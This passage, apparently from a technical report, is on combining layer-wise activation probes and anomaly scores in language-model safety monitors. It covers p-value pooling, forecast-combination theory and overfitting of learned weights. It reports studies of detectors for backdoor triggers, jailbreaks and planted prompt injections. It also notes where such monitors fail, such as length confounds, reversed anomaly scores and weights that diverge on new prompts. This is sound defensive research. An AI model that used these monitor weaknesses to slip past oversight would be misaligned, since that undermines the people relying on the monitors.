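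For 32 layers, a guarantee of 8% is very weak, and the factor behind it, chosen to protect against independent evidence, is too large if the layers are known to be similar. In one of the paper's examples, where all the experts have the same evidence, averaging achieves the full reduction in error, while extremizing by 1.70 achieves only 51% of it. The method also multiplies probabilities rather than log-odds, so it can produce values above 100%. With a base rate of 10% and an average of 90%, it gives 146%, which a designer would have to cap.

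### Objections to extremizing

Satopää and colleagues criticise the practice of computing an average from an implausible model and then correcting it with a multiplier fitted to past outcomes. The multiplier can overfit, and it does little to explain why the correction is needed or when it will fail. They instead derive the multiplier from how much the forecasters' information overlaps. This is easier for layers than for people, because a developer can measure the correlations between layers directly, whereas a forecaster may make only one forecast on a question.

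A multiplier that is right on average can be wrong for a particular case. In the partial-information model, the ratio between the ideal forecast and the average on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale can take any value, including a negative one. Satopää and colleagues prove only that, when forecasters differ in how much they know, moving the average slightly towards the extreme is more likely to help than to harm. The error can be large when the layers are unequal. For the two layers with separations of 1.5 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9, scores of 1.5 and 2.0 had an average log-likelihood ratio of 1.40 and a correct combined value of 0.55. Any multiplier above 1 moves that average further from the correct value. Weights that allow for the correlations solve this problem, but the designer has to estimate them, and in forecasting practice equal weights often beat estimated ones.

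Extremizing also assumes that the individual forecasts aren't already too extreme. If every probe's log-likelihood ratios are twice as large as the evidence justifies, the correct multiplier for 32 layers at a correlation of 0.9 is half of 1.11, or 0.55, which pulls the average towards the base rate. A designer can fit the multiplier on labelled prompts that the probes weren't trained on, and let it fall below 1.

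A constant positive multiplier doesn't change how prompts rank, so it has no effect on which prompts are flagged when the designer sets the threshold from the scores of known safe prompts. It matters when the designer treats the result as a probability, for instance by flagging every prompt with more than a 50% chance of being unsafe. Improving the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate requires changing the weights or switching between the linear and logarithmic pools.

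## Combining layers when only safe examples are available

The best weights for correlated layers, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, depend on how unsafe prompts score, so a developer who has only ordinary traffic can't compute them. The monitor then has to measure how far a prompt's activations are from typical safe activations at each layer. Researchers call this task anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, and most of their experiments use image classifiers.

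### Turning a distance into a p-value

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If safe prompts have an average activation $\mu_\ell$ and a covariance matrix $V_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the distance is

$$d_\ell=\sqrt{(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)^\top V_\ell^{-1}(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)}.$$

This score measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction, so a small shift where safe prompts hardly vary can count for more than a large shift where they vary a lot. In Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance matrix $V_\ell$ has about 6.4 million distinct entries. These are hard to estimate from few examples, so developers who have only a few often keep just the variances on the diagonal.

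Distances from different layers have different scales. To make them comparable, the developer sets aside $n$ safe prompts and counts how many lie at least as far out as the new prompt:

$$q_\ell=\frac{1+\#\{i: d_\ell^{(i)}\ge d_\ell\}}{n+1}.$$

This is the layer's p-value, written $q_\ell$ because $p_\ell$ already stands for a probe's probability. If 49 of 999 safe prompts lie at least as far out, $q_\ell=0.05$. This means that about 5% of safe prompts are at least this unusual at this layer, not that the prompt has a 5% chance of being safe. Among safe prompts, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the distance.

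Flagging a prompt whenever any layer has a p-value below 0.05 would flag too many safe prompts. The share of safe prompts flagged would be 81% if the model had 32 independent layers and 5% if all 32 were identical, and real layers fall somewhere in between.

### Rules for combining p-values

Fisher's method adds up logarithms:

$$F=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log q_\ell.$$

If the layers are independent, $F$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom for safe prompts, which gives the combined p-value. When all 32 layers have $q_\ell=0.05$, $F$ is 191.7 and the combined p-value is about one in 90 trillion. But if the layers are identical, the correct combined p-value is 0.05.

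Brown's correction keeps $F$ and changes the distribution. Independent layers give $F$ a variance of $4L$, and identical layers give it $4L^2$. The developer estimates the actual variance $v$ from the correlations between layers, then compares $F/c$ with a chi-square distribution with $f$ degrees of freedom, where

$$c=\frac{v}{4L},\qquad f=\frac{8L^2}{v}.$$

For 32 identical layers, $c=32$ and $f=2$, which gives exactly 0.05.

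Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by $L$, the number of layers, and caps the result at 1. It is valid however the layers' p-values depend on each other. With 200 safe prompts, no p-value can be below 1/201, so the combined value for 32 layers is always at least 32/201, or about 0.16. To flag anything at a 1% false-positive rate with 32 layers, the developer needs at least 3,199 safe prompts.

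Simes's rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and takes the minimum of $L\,q_{(i)}/i$. The result can be small because one p-value is very small or because many are moderately small. The rule is valid when the layers are independent and under common kinds of positive dependence. To make it valid under every kind of dependence, the developer has to multiply the result by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1L$, which is 4.06 for 32 layers.

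The Cauchy combination averages $\tan[(0.5-q_\ell)\pi]$ over the layers and converts the average back to a p-value. Very small p-values dominate the average, so a small combined p-value is approximately correct under many kinds of correlation between layers. But p-values near 1 also have a large effect, and a layer with a p-value of 0.999 exactly cancels one with a p-value of 0.001.

Vovk and Wang (2020) studied averages of p-values. Twice the plain average is a valid p-value however the layers depend on each other. To see why, suppose the average is at most $\alpha/2$ for a fraction $a$ of safe prompts. Each layer's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over safe prompts, so their mean over any fraction $a$ of these prompts is at least $a/2$. The same is true of the mean of the layers' average. Since that mean can't exceed $\alpha/2$ over the chosen prompts, $a$ is at most $\alpha$.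 *p-DkNN* (2022), a detector based on nearest neighbours, draws on Vovk and Wang's framework to average p-values across layers.

| Rule | Dependence it allows | 32 layers at 0.05 | One layer at 0.0001, 31 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | none | $10^{-14}$ | 0.57 |
| Brown | known correlations | 0.05 if identical | 0.57 if independent |
| Bonferroni | any | 1 | 0.003 |
| Simes | none or positive | 0.05 | 0.003 |
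| Cauchy | many kinds, approximately | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Twice the average | any | 0.10 | 0.97 |

A developer can also avoid assumptions about dependence between layers by treating the combined number as one more score. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* does this by comparing each input's combined statistic with those of held-out normal inputs, which gives a second p-value. For example, if 32 layers are identical and a prompt has a p-value of 0.05 at each one, its $F$ is 191.7. 5% of safe prompts have an $F$ at least that high, so the final p-value is 0.05. The same argument justifies conformal thresholds. The false-positive rate is correct for any combining rule as long as future safe traffic resembles the held-out prompts, so the developer can choose a rule based on which anomalies it catches.

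### One loud layer or many quiet ones

Suppose safe prompts have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 at each of 32 layers. One kind of anomaly raises the score of a single middle layer by 4, and another raises every layer's score by 0.7. The table shows approximate detection rates for four summaries of the layer scores, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of safe prompts.

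| Summary of the scores | One layer, independent | All layers, independent | One layer, ρ = 0.9 | All layers, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score | 72% | 10% | 87% | 6% |
| Sum | 5% | 95% | 1% | 6% |
| Distance using $\Sigma^{-1}$ | 29% | 28% | over 99% | 1% |
| Squared jumps between neighbours | 20% | 1% | over 99% | 1% |

When the layers are independent, the maximum detects a large signal in a single layer, and the sum detects a weak signal spread across all of them. The third summary is a Mahalanobis distance computed on the layer scores, $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$, where $z$ holds the standardised scores. With independent layers it has no preferred direction, so it detects both kinds of signal moderately well. When the correlation is 0.9, it becomes extremely sensitive to one layer departing from the others, because the scores of safe prompts nearly always move together.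 For the same reason, it is almost insensitive to a small rise in every layer. None of the four summaries detects that rise, because the 32 layers hold only as much evidence as 1.11 independent ones.

The last row is a simple trajectory summary, which measures how the score changes from layer to layer. If the score rises by the same amount at every layer, these differences stay the same, so the summary can't detect the rise. Other trajectory methods treat the scores as a curve over depth. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, object that some layers may be irrelevant to the anomaly and that there is no settled way to compare two curves.

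In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) subtract each layer's mean on normal data from its score, divide by the standard deviation, and take the maximum across layers. In a language model, a signal confined to one layer is probably rare, because the residual stream carries it forward. A signal across several neighbouring layers is more plausible.

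### Layer weights tuned on the anomalies

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) made the layer-wise Mahalanobis distance a standard method for image classifiers. At each layer, its detector finds the nearest category average, changes the image slightly to move it closer to that average, and records the remaining distance. A logistic regression then sets a weight for each layer.

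*Igeood* (2022) explains that that regression learns from a mixture of normal and anomalous images, so the method had examples of the anomalies it was supposed to discover. Lee and colleagues also offered a version that replaces real anomalies with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the classifier. In the comparison in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, this version caught 86.1% of anomalies on average when flagging 5% of normal images, but only 41.9% in the worst of 18 combinations of network, normal images and anomalies.

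Choi and colleagues show that substitute anomalies can badly mislead a detector. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and used celebrity portraits as the anomalies to detect. One detector had learned from blurred images as substitute anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.941 on very dark portraits, 0.458 at normal brightness and 0.004 on very bright ones, where it rated the CIFAR-10 photograph as more anomalous in nearly every pair of a photograph and a portrait. Their own detector, which used no substitute anomalies, stayed between 0.774 and 0.976.

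The Mahalanobis distance doesn't need categories. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a single average over all normal images works as well as one average per category. This matters for a safety monitor because safe prompts don't come in labelled categories.

### What image experiments found

The detector in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* is built without examples of anomalies. For each channel (one of the feature maps a layer computes), it takes the channel's largest value across the image and converts it to a p-value. It then combines the channels within each layer by Simes's rule and the layers by Fisher's. On average, it caught 96.4% of anomalies when flagging 5% of normal images. Using Simes's rule for the layers as well lowered this to 95.3%, which suggests that most of these anomalies affected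 layers at many depths. With a single layer, the best of the three late positions tested caught 64.7%, though an earlier layer might have done better.

Li and colleagues tested Fisher, Cauchy and three multiple-testing procedures, one of which flags an image exactly when the Simes condition holds. Their best results came from measuring each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images. On CIFAR-10, using only the last layer missed 24.1% of anomalies. Combining layers reduced this to 7.5% with Fisher, 9.5% with Cauchy and 10.7% with the Simes condition. Fisher had the lowest miss rate even though its independence assumption is false.

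*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) studied seven kinds of pretrained image model. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the final layer, and only slightly when it did. As more layers were averaged, detection improved steadily for versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but barely changed for models trained on labelled categories. Combining three to six well-chosen layers usually gave the largest gain, and long combinations made detection worse in the larger CLIP model. Similarity between layers also fell faster with distance in CLIP, which fits the expectation that less correlated layers add more when combined.

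To select layers without seeing anomalies, they computed the fused scores of unlabelled normal images for each candidate set of layers and chose the set whose scores were most concentrated. The table below compares the same kind of score computed from one layer and from several.

| Source | Setting | Anomalies missed, one layer | Anomalies missed, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* | two networks, 18 pairings | 35.3% | 3.6% |
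| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 24.1% | 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 67.8% | 34.8% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, energy score | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Meza De la Jara and colleagues | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Meza De la Jara and colleagues | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |

All rows use a threshold that flags 5% of normal images. The averages include some datasets on which combining layers did worse. With the energy score, which comes from a classifier's raw outputs, Fisher's rule missed 40.0% of house-number images, while the last layer missed 34.1%. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the chosen layers missed 45.6% of one set of scene photographs, up from 37.4%.

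In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) found a case where pooling failed on average. They computed an energy score at every layer of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tried three ways of combining the scores.

| Detector | AUROC, similar anomalies | AUROC, very different anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer alone | 0.876 | 0.912 |
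| Best hidden layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, autoencoder | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

The hidden layers held useful information, but no pooling rule recovered it. Some of the most informative layers gave anomalies *lower* energy than normal images, so using them required knowing in hindsight both which layers to choose and whether high or low energy indicated an anomaly.

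Equal weights can still do well. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) measures an image's similarity to the nearest category average at each of several layers, then takes the unweighted mean of those similarities. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.950, against 0.927 for the next best detector. On ImageNet it came first with one network and second with another, 3.5 points behind a method that did poorly with the first network. The rival detectors differ in more than the number of layers they use, so these margins don't measure the benefit of combining layers.

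### A test on language models

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) apply the idea to four models with 28 to 48 layers. At the last token of the prompt, they take the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and compute its distance from normal, using the variance of each coordinate but ignoring correlations between coordinates. They standardise these distances and combine them across layers with the $\Sigma^{-1}$ distance. Because the estimate of $\Sigma$ is noisy with only 200 safe examples, they shrink it towards a diagonal matrix.

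Their main test concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger in the prompt. For each model, they built 14 backdoored versions and compared the full detector with one that reads only the third-from-last layer.

| Model | Triggers missed, one layer | Triggers missed, all layers | False positives, one layer | False positives, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
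| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Reading every layer produced a large gain only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the signs of several backdoors appeared mainly in middle layers, which the single-layer detector doesn't read. On Gemma-2, the signal nearly always appeared in late layers, and reading every layer slightly increased both false positives and false negatives. The comparison also somewhat favours the full detector, since it flags more safe prompts on every model. Both detectors exceeded the intended false-positive rate of 10%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of safe examples.

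The averages for Llama-3 are nearly equal, but the results for individual backdoors differ widely. Reading all layers cut the share of missed triggers from 41.5% to 5.5% for one backdoor but raised it from 0.5% to 30% for another. Reading every layer is therefore useful mostly because it avoids the risk of picking the wrong one. Min and colleagues found some evidence that different threats show up at different depths, with jailbreaks strongest in early layers, planted instructions in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. A developer who doesn't know which threat to expect has no good way to choose a single layer.

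### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Min and colleagues also tested their detector on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak. It flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, 61% on Gemma-2-9B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, while flagging 13% to 22% of safe prompts. A detector trained on labelled examples separated the same requests almost perfectly on all four models, with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but it needed more computation because it ran the model dozens of times per prompt. Still, the models represented the harm, and measuring unusualness detected only part of it.

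Distance from safe examples can even rank harmful texts as less unusual than harmless ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers to summarise how each text's activations change across the layers of a small Qwen model, then measured the text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200–250 normal texts. Hateful posts tended to be closer to the normal texts than ordinary posts were, giving an AUROC of 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine numbers reached 0.644. On toxic chat messages, the AUROC was 0.457 for the distance and 0.656 for the classifier.

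This happens because the hateful posts vary less than ordinary posts. A group's average squared distance from a fixed reference is the squared distance of its centre from that reference plus the group's spread around its centre. The centre of the hateful posts was farther out, which raised their average by 0.38 relative to ordinary posts, but their smaller spread lowered it by 2.08. Ordinary posts cover all sorts of topics, so many of them lie far from the average.

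Saghir tested this by moving the hateful posts' feature points apart until both groups had equal spread, which raised the AUROC to 0.545. Spam was more spread out than normal messages, and equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. No general correction for spread would therefore help in both cases.

Differences in text length can make a score look better at detecting unsafe text than it is. One of the scores that Saghir adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length. On jailbreaks, matching the lengths lowered the same score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455, so much of its apparent success had come from detecting length.

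These reversals don't show that every anomaly score fails. Saghir's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and of ten further datasets, five gave results above chance and five were inconclusive. Prompt injections were among those detected above chance, with an AUROC of 0.711. Min and colleagues' detector, calibrated on safe examples from the same setting, caught every planted text instruction in emails and coding questions, with false-positive rates of 13% to 19%. Anomaly detection may suit such attacks because they make the model's processing abnormal, whereas a hateful post can be ordinary text in every other respect.

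A developer with a few labelled examples can at least check whether the score is backwards. When Saghir used a separate labelled set to choose the direction, the AUROC for hateful posts rose from 0.444 to 0.556, still well below the classifier's 0.644. For known dangers, a developer with labels is better off training a probe on them. The anomaly score is more useful alongside that probe, to flag prompts that are far from anything in the probe's training data.

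## How learned weights overfit, and what restrains them

The formula $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives the best weights when every layer's separation and every correlation are known. In practice, designers estimate these from a limited number of labelled prompts, and errors in the estimates become errors in the weights. Economists have had the same problem for more than fifty years and have often found that learned weights do worse than a plain average.

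### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. If each forecast is right on average and the errors have covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$, these weights are

$$w=\frac{\Sigma_e^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma_e^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. For layers, this is a familiar rule in another form. Applied to the estimates $s_\ell/\delta_\ell$ from the covariance intersection example, the Bates–Granger weights rank prompts exactly as $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ does.

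Plain averages repeatedly match or beat the weights that, in theory, give the smallest error variance of any weights that sum to 1. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the name of this puzzle to Stock and Watson, who forecast output growth in seven developed countries in 2004 and found the plain average among the best methods. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly data in M4, a recent forecasting competition. They also report that weights fitted by ordinary regression do very poorly when there are many forecasts to combine, as is usual with layers.

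Bates and Granger themselves doubted that forecasters could estimate the correlations well, so they suggested ignoring them and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared errors. In larger tests in 1974 and 1983, this worked better than trying to account for the correlations.

### Why the average is hard to beat

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the error in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the arithmetic for two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$ with weights $w$ and $1-w$. Let $V(w)$ be the error variance at a fixed weight and $w^*$ the best weight. If a forecaster estimates the weight from separate data and gets $w^*$ on average, the error variance is

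$$V(w^*)+\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

Equal weights have no estimation error, but they are off target by a fixed amount:

$$V(\tfrac12)=V(w^*)+(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2).$$

Estimated weights therefore outperform equal weights only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half. If the best weight is 0.6, the standard error must be below 0.1, which requires about 24 past cases when the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated and about 470 when their correlation is 0.9.

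Qian and colleagues cite a result by Elliott that even the largest possible gain over equal weights is often too small to outweigh the estimation error. Forecasters also usually discard poor candidates before averaging, so the remaining ones deserve similar weights. Qian and colleagues also suspect that publication bias makes the plain average look better than it is, because people rarely emphasise it when it does badly.

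Economies also change, so weights fitted to old data can be wrong for new data. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) repeats Timmermann's observation that the instability that makes fitted weights unreliable is also a reason to combine forecasts. A monitor's weights can fail in the same way when prompts come from a new source.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that many comparisons of estimated and equal weights could not have detected a difference. In one of their simulations, the best weight was 0.25, far from the equal weight of 0.5, but the standard test detected an advantage for the estimated weight less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. A study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that equal weights are as good.

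Qian and colleagues add that the right method depends on what combining can achieve. When one candidate forecast is already about as good as any combination, the sensible goal is to match it. In other cases the best combination is clearly better than every candidate, but finding it takes more data. With $K$ forecasts and $T$ past cases, the unavoidable extra error scales as $\log(K)/T$ for matching the best candidate and as $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ for finding the best weights. For 32 forecasts and 2,000 cases, the second expression is about 38 times the first, though the theory doesn't specify the constants that multiply them.

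Strongly correlated layers of similar quality belong to the first case. Thirty-two layers with a separation of 1.5 each and a within-class correlation of 0.9 have a combined separation of only 1.58, so learned weights can add little.

Qian and colleagues also warn against treating the average as safe. If one forecast captures everything predictable and another always gives the long-run mean, averaging them loses a quarter of the predictable variance. Averaging a good layer with a useless one is a similar mistake.

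### How correlation magnifies small errors

The two-layer formula shows where extreme weights come from. Let $\hat\delta_1$ and $\hat\delta_2$ be the measured separations. Then

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{\hat\delta_1-\hat\delta_2}{1-\rho},\qquad w_1+w_2=\frac{\hat\delta_1+\hat\delta_2}{1+\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.99, $\Sigma$ is nearly singular because its two columns are almost the same. The formula then multiplies any error in the difference between the layers by 100, while it roughly halves an error in their sum. If both layers have a true separation of 1.5, the right weights are 0.75 each. With 100 labelled prompts per class, the measured difference between the layers has a standard error of 0.02, so an ordinary sample could give separations of 1.51 and 1.49. The weights would then be 1.75 and −0.25.

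Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, made the first thorough study of such negative weights in forecasting. They find that highly correlated forecasts with similar variances can produce these weights, which are just as unstable. Combining more forecasts makes negative weights more likely, because many moderate correlations can together give a forecast a negative weight even when none is extreme.

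On prompts like those in training, these swings in the weights reduce accuracy less than their size suggests. When two equally accurate forecasts are combined, estimating the weight from $T$ past cases raises the error variance by about $1/T$ of its minimum, whatever the correlation. Large opposing weights mostly multiply the difference between two scores, which is tiny for highly correlated layers. This protection lasts only while the correlation stays as high as it was in training. If a new kind of prompt makes the two layers' scores diverge, weights of 15 and −14 turn a small disagreement into a very large combined score.

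### How many labelled prompts the weights need

Statisticians worked out the cost of estimated weights for linear discriminant analysis, the method that computes $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta$ from a sample. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the error rate when both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance. For $L$ layers and $N$ labelled prompts per class, their result means that the learned weights have a separation on new prompts of about

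$$\delta_{\text{learned}}\approx\frac{\delta_S^2}{\sqrt{\delta_S^2+2L/N}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{L}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_S$ is the separation that perfectly known weights would reach. The fraction holds the cost of estimating the separations, and the last square root holds the cost of estimating the covariances. The formula becomes exact as $L$ and $N$ grow in proportion.

Dobriban and Wager derived an equivalent formula in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) and credited it to Deev and Raudys, who published it in the early 1970s. In *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* (2004), Raudys and Young reviewed this Soviet work on small training samples, most of which Western researchers did not know about.

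For the 32 layers with separations of 1.5 and correlations of 0.9, $\delta_S$ is 1.58. The table also gives the separation the designer would measure by testing the weights on the same prompts used to fit them.

| Labelled prompts per class | Separation on the training prompts | Separation on new prompts | Detection at 1% false positives, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.38 | 1.06 | 10% |
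| 100 | 1.94 | 1.29 | 15% |
| 400 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 23% |
| Equal weights, no fitting | – | 1.58 | 23% |

With 100 prompts per class, the learned weights do worse than any single layer, even though they look much better than a single layer on their training prompts. They need about 400 prompts per class to match one layer. Errors in the estimated separations and covariances both reduce performance. With 100 prompts per class, the weights would reach 1.41 if the covariances were known and only the separations were estimated, and 1.45 if the separations were known and only the covariances were estimated.

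Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations, and that works well here. A designer who weights each layer by its measured separation alone gets 1.58 with 100 prompts per class. The layers share most of their errors, so their measured separations are too high or too low together, and the weights stay nearly equal.

This example favours equal weights, which are exactly right here because the layers are equally good. In the next table, the average separation is still 1.5 and the correlations are still 0.9, but half the layers are better than the other half.

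| Separations of the 32 layers | Equal weights | Learned, 100 per class | Learned, 1,000 per class | Perfectly known weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| 16 at 1.55, 16 at 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| 16 at 1.65, 16 at 1.35 | 1.58 | 2.76 | 3.08 | 3.11 |

In the last row, learned weights clearly outperform equal weights with only 100 prompts per class. They subtract the average of the weaker half of the layers from that of the stronger half, which cancels the error the layers share. Gains this large may not occur in practice, because the cancellation depends on every pair of layers having exactly the same correlation, and neighbouring layers are probably more alike than distant ones. Still, the table shows that the case for equal weights depends on the layers being of similar quality.

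Claeskens and colleagues give a general bound on what ignoring correlations can cost. If $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the error variance is at most

$$\frac{(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})^2}{4\,\lambda_{\max}\lambda_{\min}}$$

times the smallest possible. For 32 layers at a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 28.9 and 0.1, and the bound is 73. The true cost lies anywhere from nothing, as with equally good layers, to that factor, so a designer has to measure how much the layers differ before choosing a rule.

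### Why concatenation needs more data still

The number of quantities that a designer has to fit differs enormously between rules. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rule | Quantities to fit when combining layers |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | none |
| Weights from separations alone | 28 separations |
| Stacking with a linear second model | 28 weights |
| $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | 28 separations and 378 correlations |
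| Concatenation | 100,352 weights |

Every row except the last also needs a probe with 3,584 weights at each layer. The designer fits those probes separately, so an error in one doesn't affect the others.

Wang and Jiang's result for known covariances gives a rough estimate of how much overfitting reduces a probe's separation between classes. Suppose a single layer and all 28 together both allow a separation of 4 with perfect weights, and the designer has 1,000 labelled prompts per class. A probe on one layer would reach 3.32, while a probe on the concatenated layers would reach only 1.09. If the extra layers raised the best possible separation to 5, concatenation would still reach only 1.66. Real probes do better because they use penalties and because the useful signal usually lies in far fewer directions than the activation has entries. Plain discriminant analysis can't be used on the concatenated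 layers, because a covariance matrix estimated from 2,000 prompts with 100,352 entries each has no inverse.

Frazier and colleagues, by contrast, trace the combination puzzle to fitting the individual forecasts first and the weights second, and argue that fitting everything at once avoids it. In a monitor, this means training all the layers' probes and their weights together, which is close to concatenation. Wu and Wei's comparison suggests that this could well be the better choice when labels are plentiful.

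### Stacking without leaking the answers

In stacking, the scores that train the second model have to come from probes that weren't trained on the same examples. A linear probe with 3,584 weights and 2,000 training prompts can normally reproduce any set of labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin flips. If the designer trains the probes and then fits the layer weights to their scores on the same 2,000 prompts, every layer looks perfect, including layers that hold no useful information. Penalties on the probes weaken this effect but don't remove it, and the second model then tends to give the most weight to the layers whose probes memorised the most.

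David Wolpert, who introduced stacking in 1992, trained the second model on predictions for examples that the first-stage models had not seen. For layer scores, the procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside a test set, and divide the remaining labelled prompts into five parts. Rewordings of one prompt, or prompts made from one template, go into the same part.
2. For each layer, train a probe on four parts and use it to score the fifth.
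3. Repeat this until each part has had its turn. Every prompt now has one score per layer from a probe that never saw it, called an out-of-fold score.
4. Fit the layer weights to the out-of-fold scores and the labels.
5. Train each layer's probe again on all five parts, and apply the weights from step 4 to the new probes' scores.
6. Measure the finished monitor on the test set.

With 32 layers this means training 192 small probes, which takes little compute once the activations are stored. The out-of-fold scores can still differ in scale, both between probes trained on different parts of the data and from the scores of the final probes, which train on a quarter more data. Standardising each probe's scores using their mean and spread on safe prompts reduces the mismatch.

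A designer with enough labels can instead train the probes on one set and fit the weights on another, which is simpler but leaves less data for each stage. Neither method reduces the estimation error from the previous tables. Out-of-fold scores show how well each layer's probe does on prompts it wasn't trained on, but with 100 prompts per class, 32 unrestrained weights will still overfit to those scores.

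### Restraining the weights

In "Stacked Regressions" (1996), Leo Breiman combined out-of-fold predictions by least squares and allowed no negative weights, which rules out large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues describe forecasting tests from 1992 in which non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the plain average and beat the other regression-based weights.

Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain part of this success in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. When the weights must also sum to 1, banning negative weights has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated covariances and then solving without the ban. This lowers the covariances of the forecasts that would otherwise have received negative weights, so the ban corrects for correlations that the sample may have overstated.

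If no weight can fall below zero, no layer can correct another's error. Radchenko and colleagues call the limit of zero arbitrary, and use the data to set a limit that may be somewhat lower. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. In many cases, lowering the limit even slightly improved results by over 10% compared with a limit of zero. The survey covers economic forecasts, so the gains may not be the same size for layers.

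**Ridge penalties.** A ridge penalty adds a cost for the sum of the squared weights. In discriminant analysis, it changes the formula to

$$w=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For two layers, the factor that multiplies errors in their difference falls from $1/(1-\rho)$ to $1/(1-\rho+\lambda)$. At a correlation of 0.99, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 lowers it from 100 to 9.1, and the factor for their sum hardly changes.

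Dobriban and Wager simulated this with 500 features, 500 training examples and correlations that fade with distance, much as they seem to between layers. Without a penalty the method did poorly. When neighbouring features were highly correlated, a mild penalty did well because the weights could still reflect the correlations. Under a very strong penalty, the weights depend only on the measured separations. How much a given penalty helps depends on the whole pattern of correlations, so the designer has to choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out prompts.

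The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and sets some weights to exactly zero, so the monitor has fewer layers to read. But when two layers are nearly interchangeable, the choice between them is close to arbitrary, and a slightly different sample can reverse it. The lasso is closely related to the constraint that weights be non-negative and sum to 1. Under that constraint the absolute values also sum to 1, which is why many of the weights are often zero there as well.

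**Covariance shrinkage.** Here the designer corrects the covariance matrix before computing any weights, by mixing it with a simpler one:

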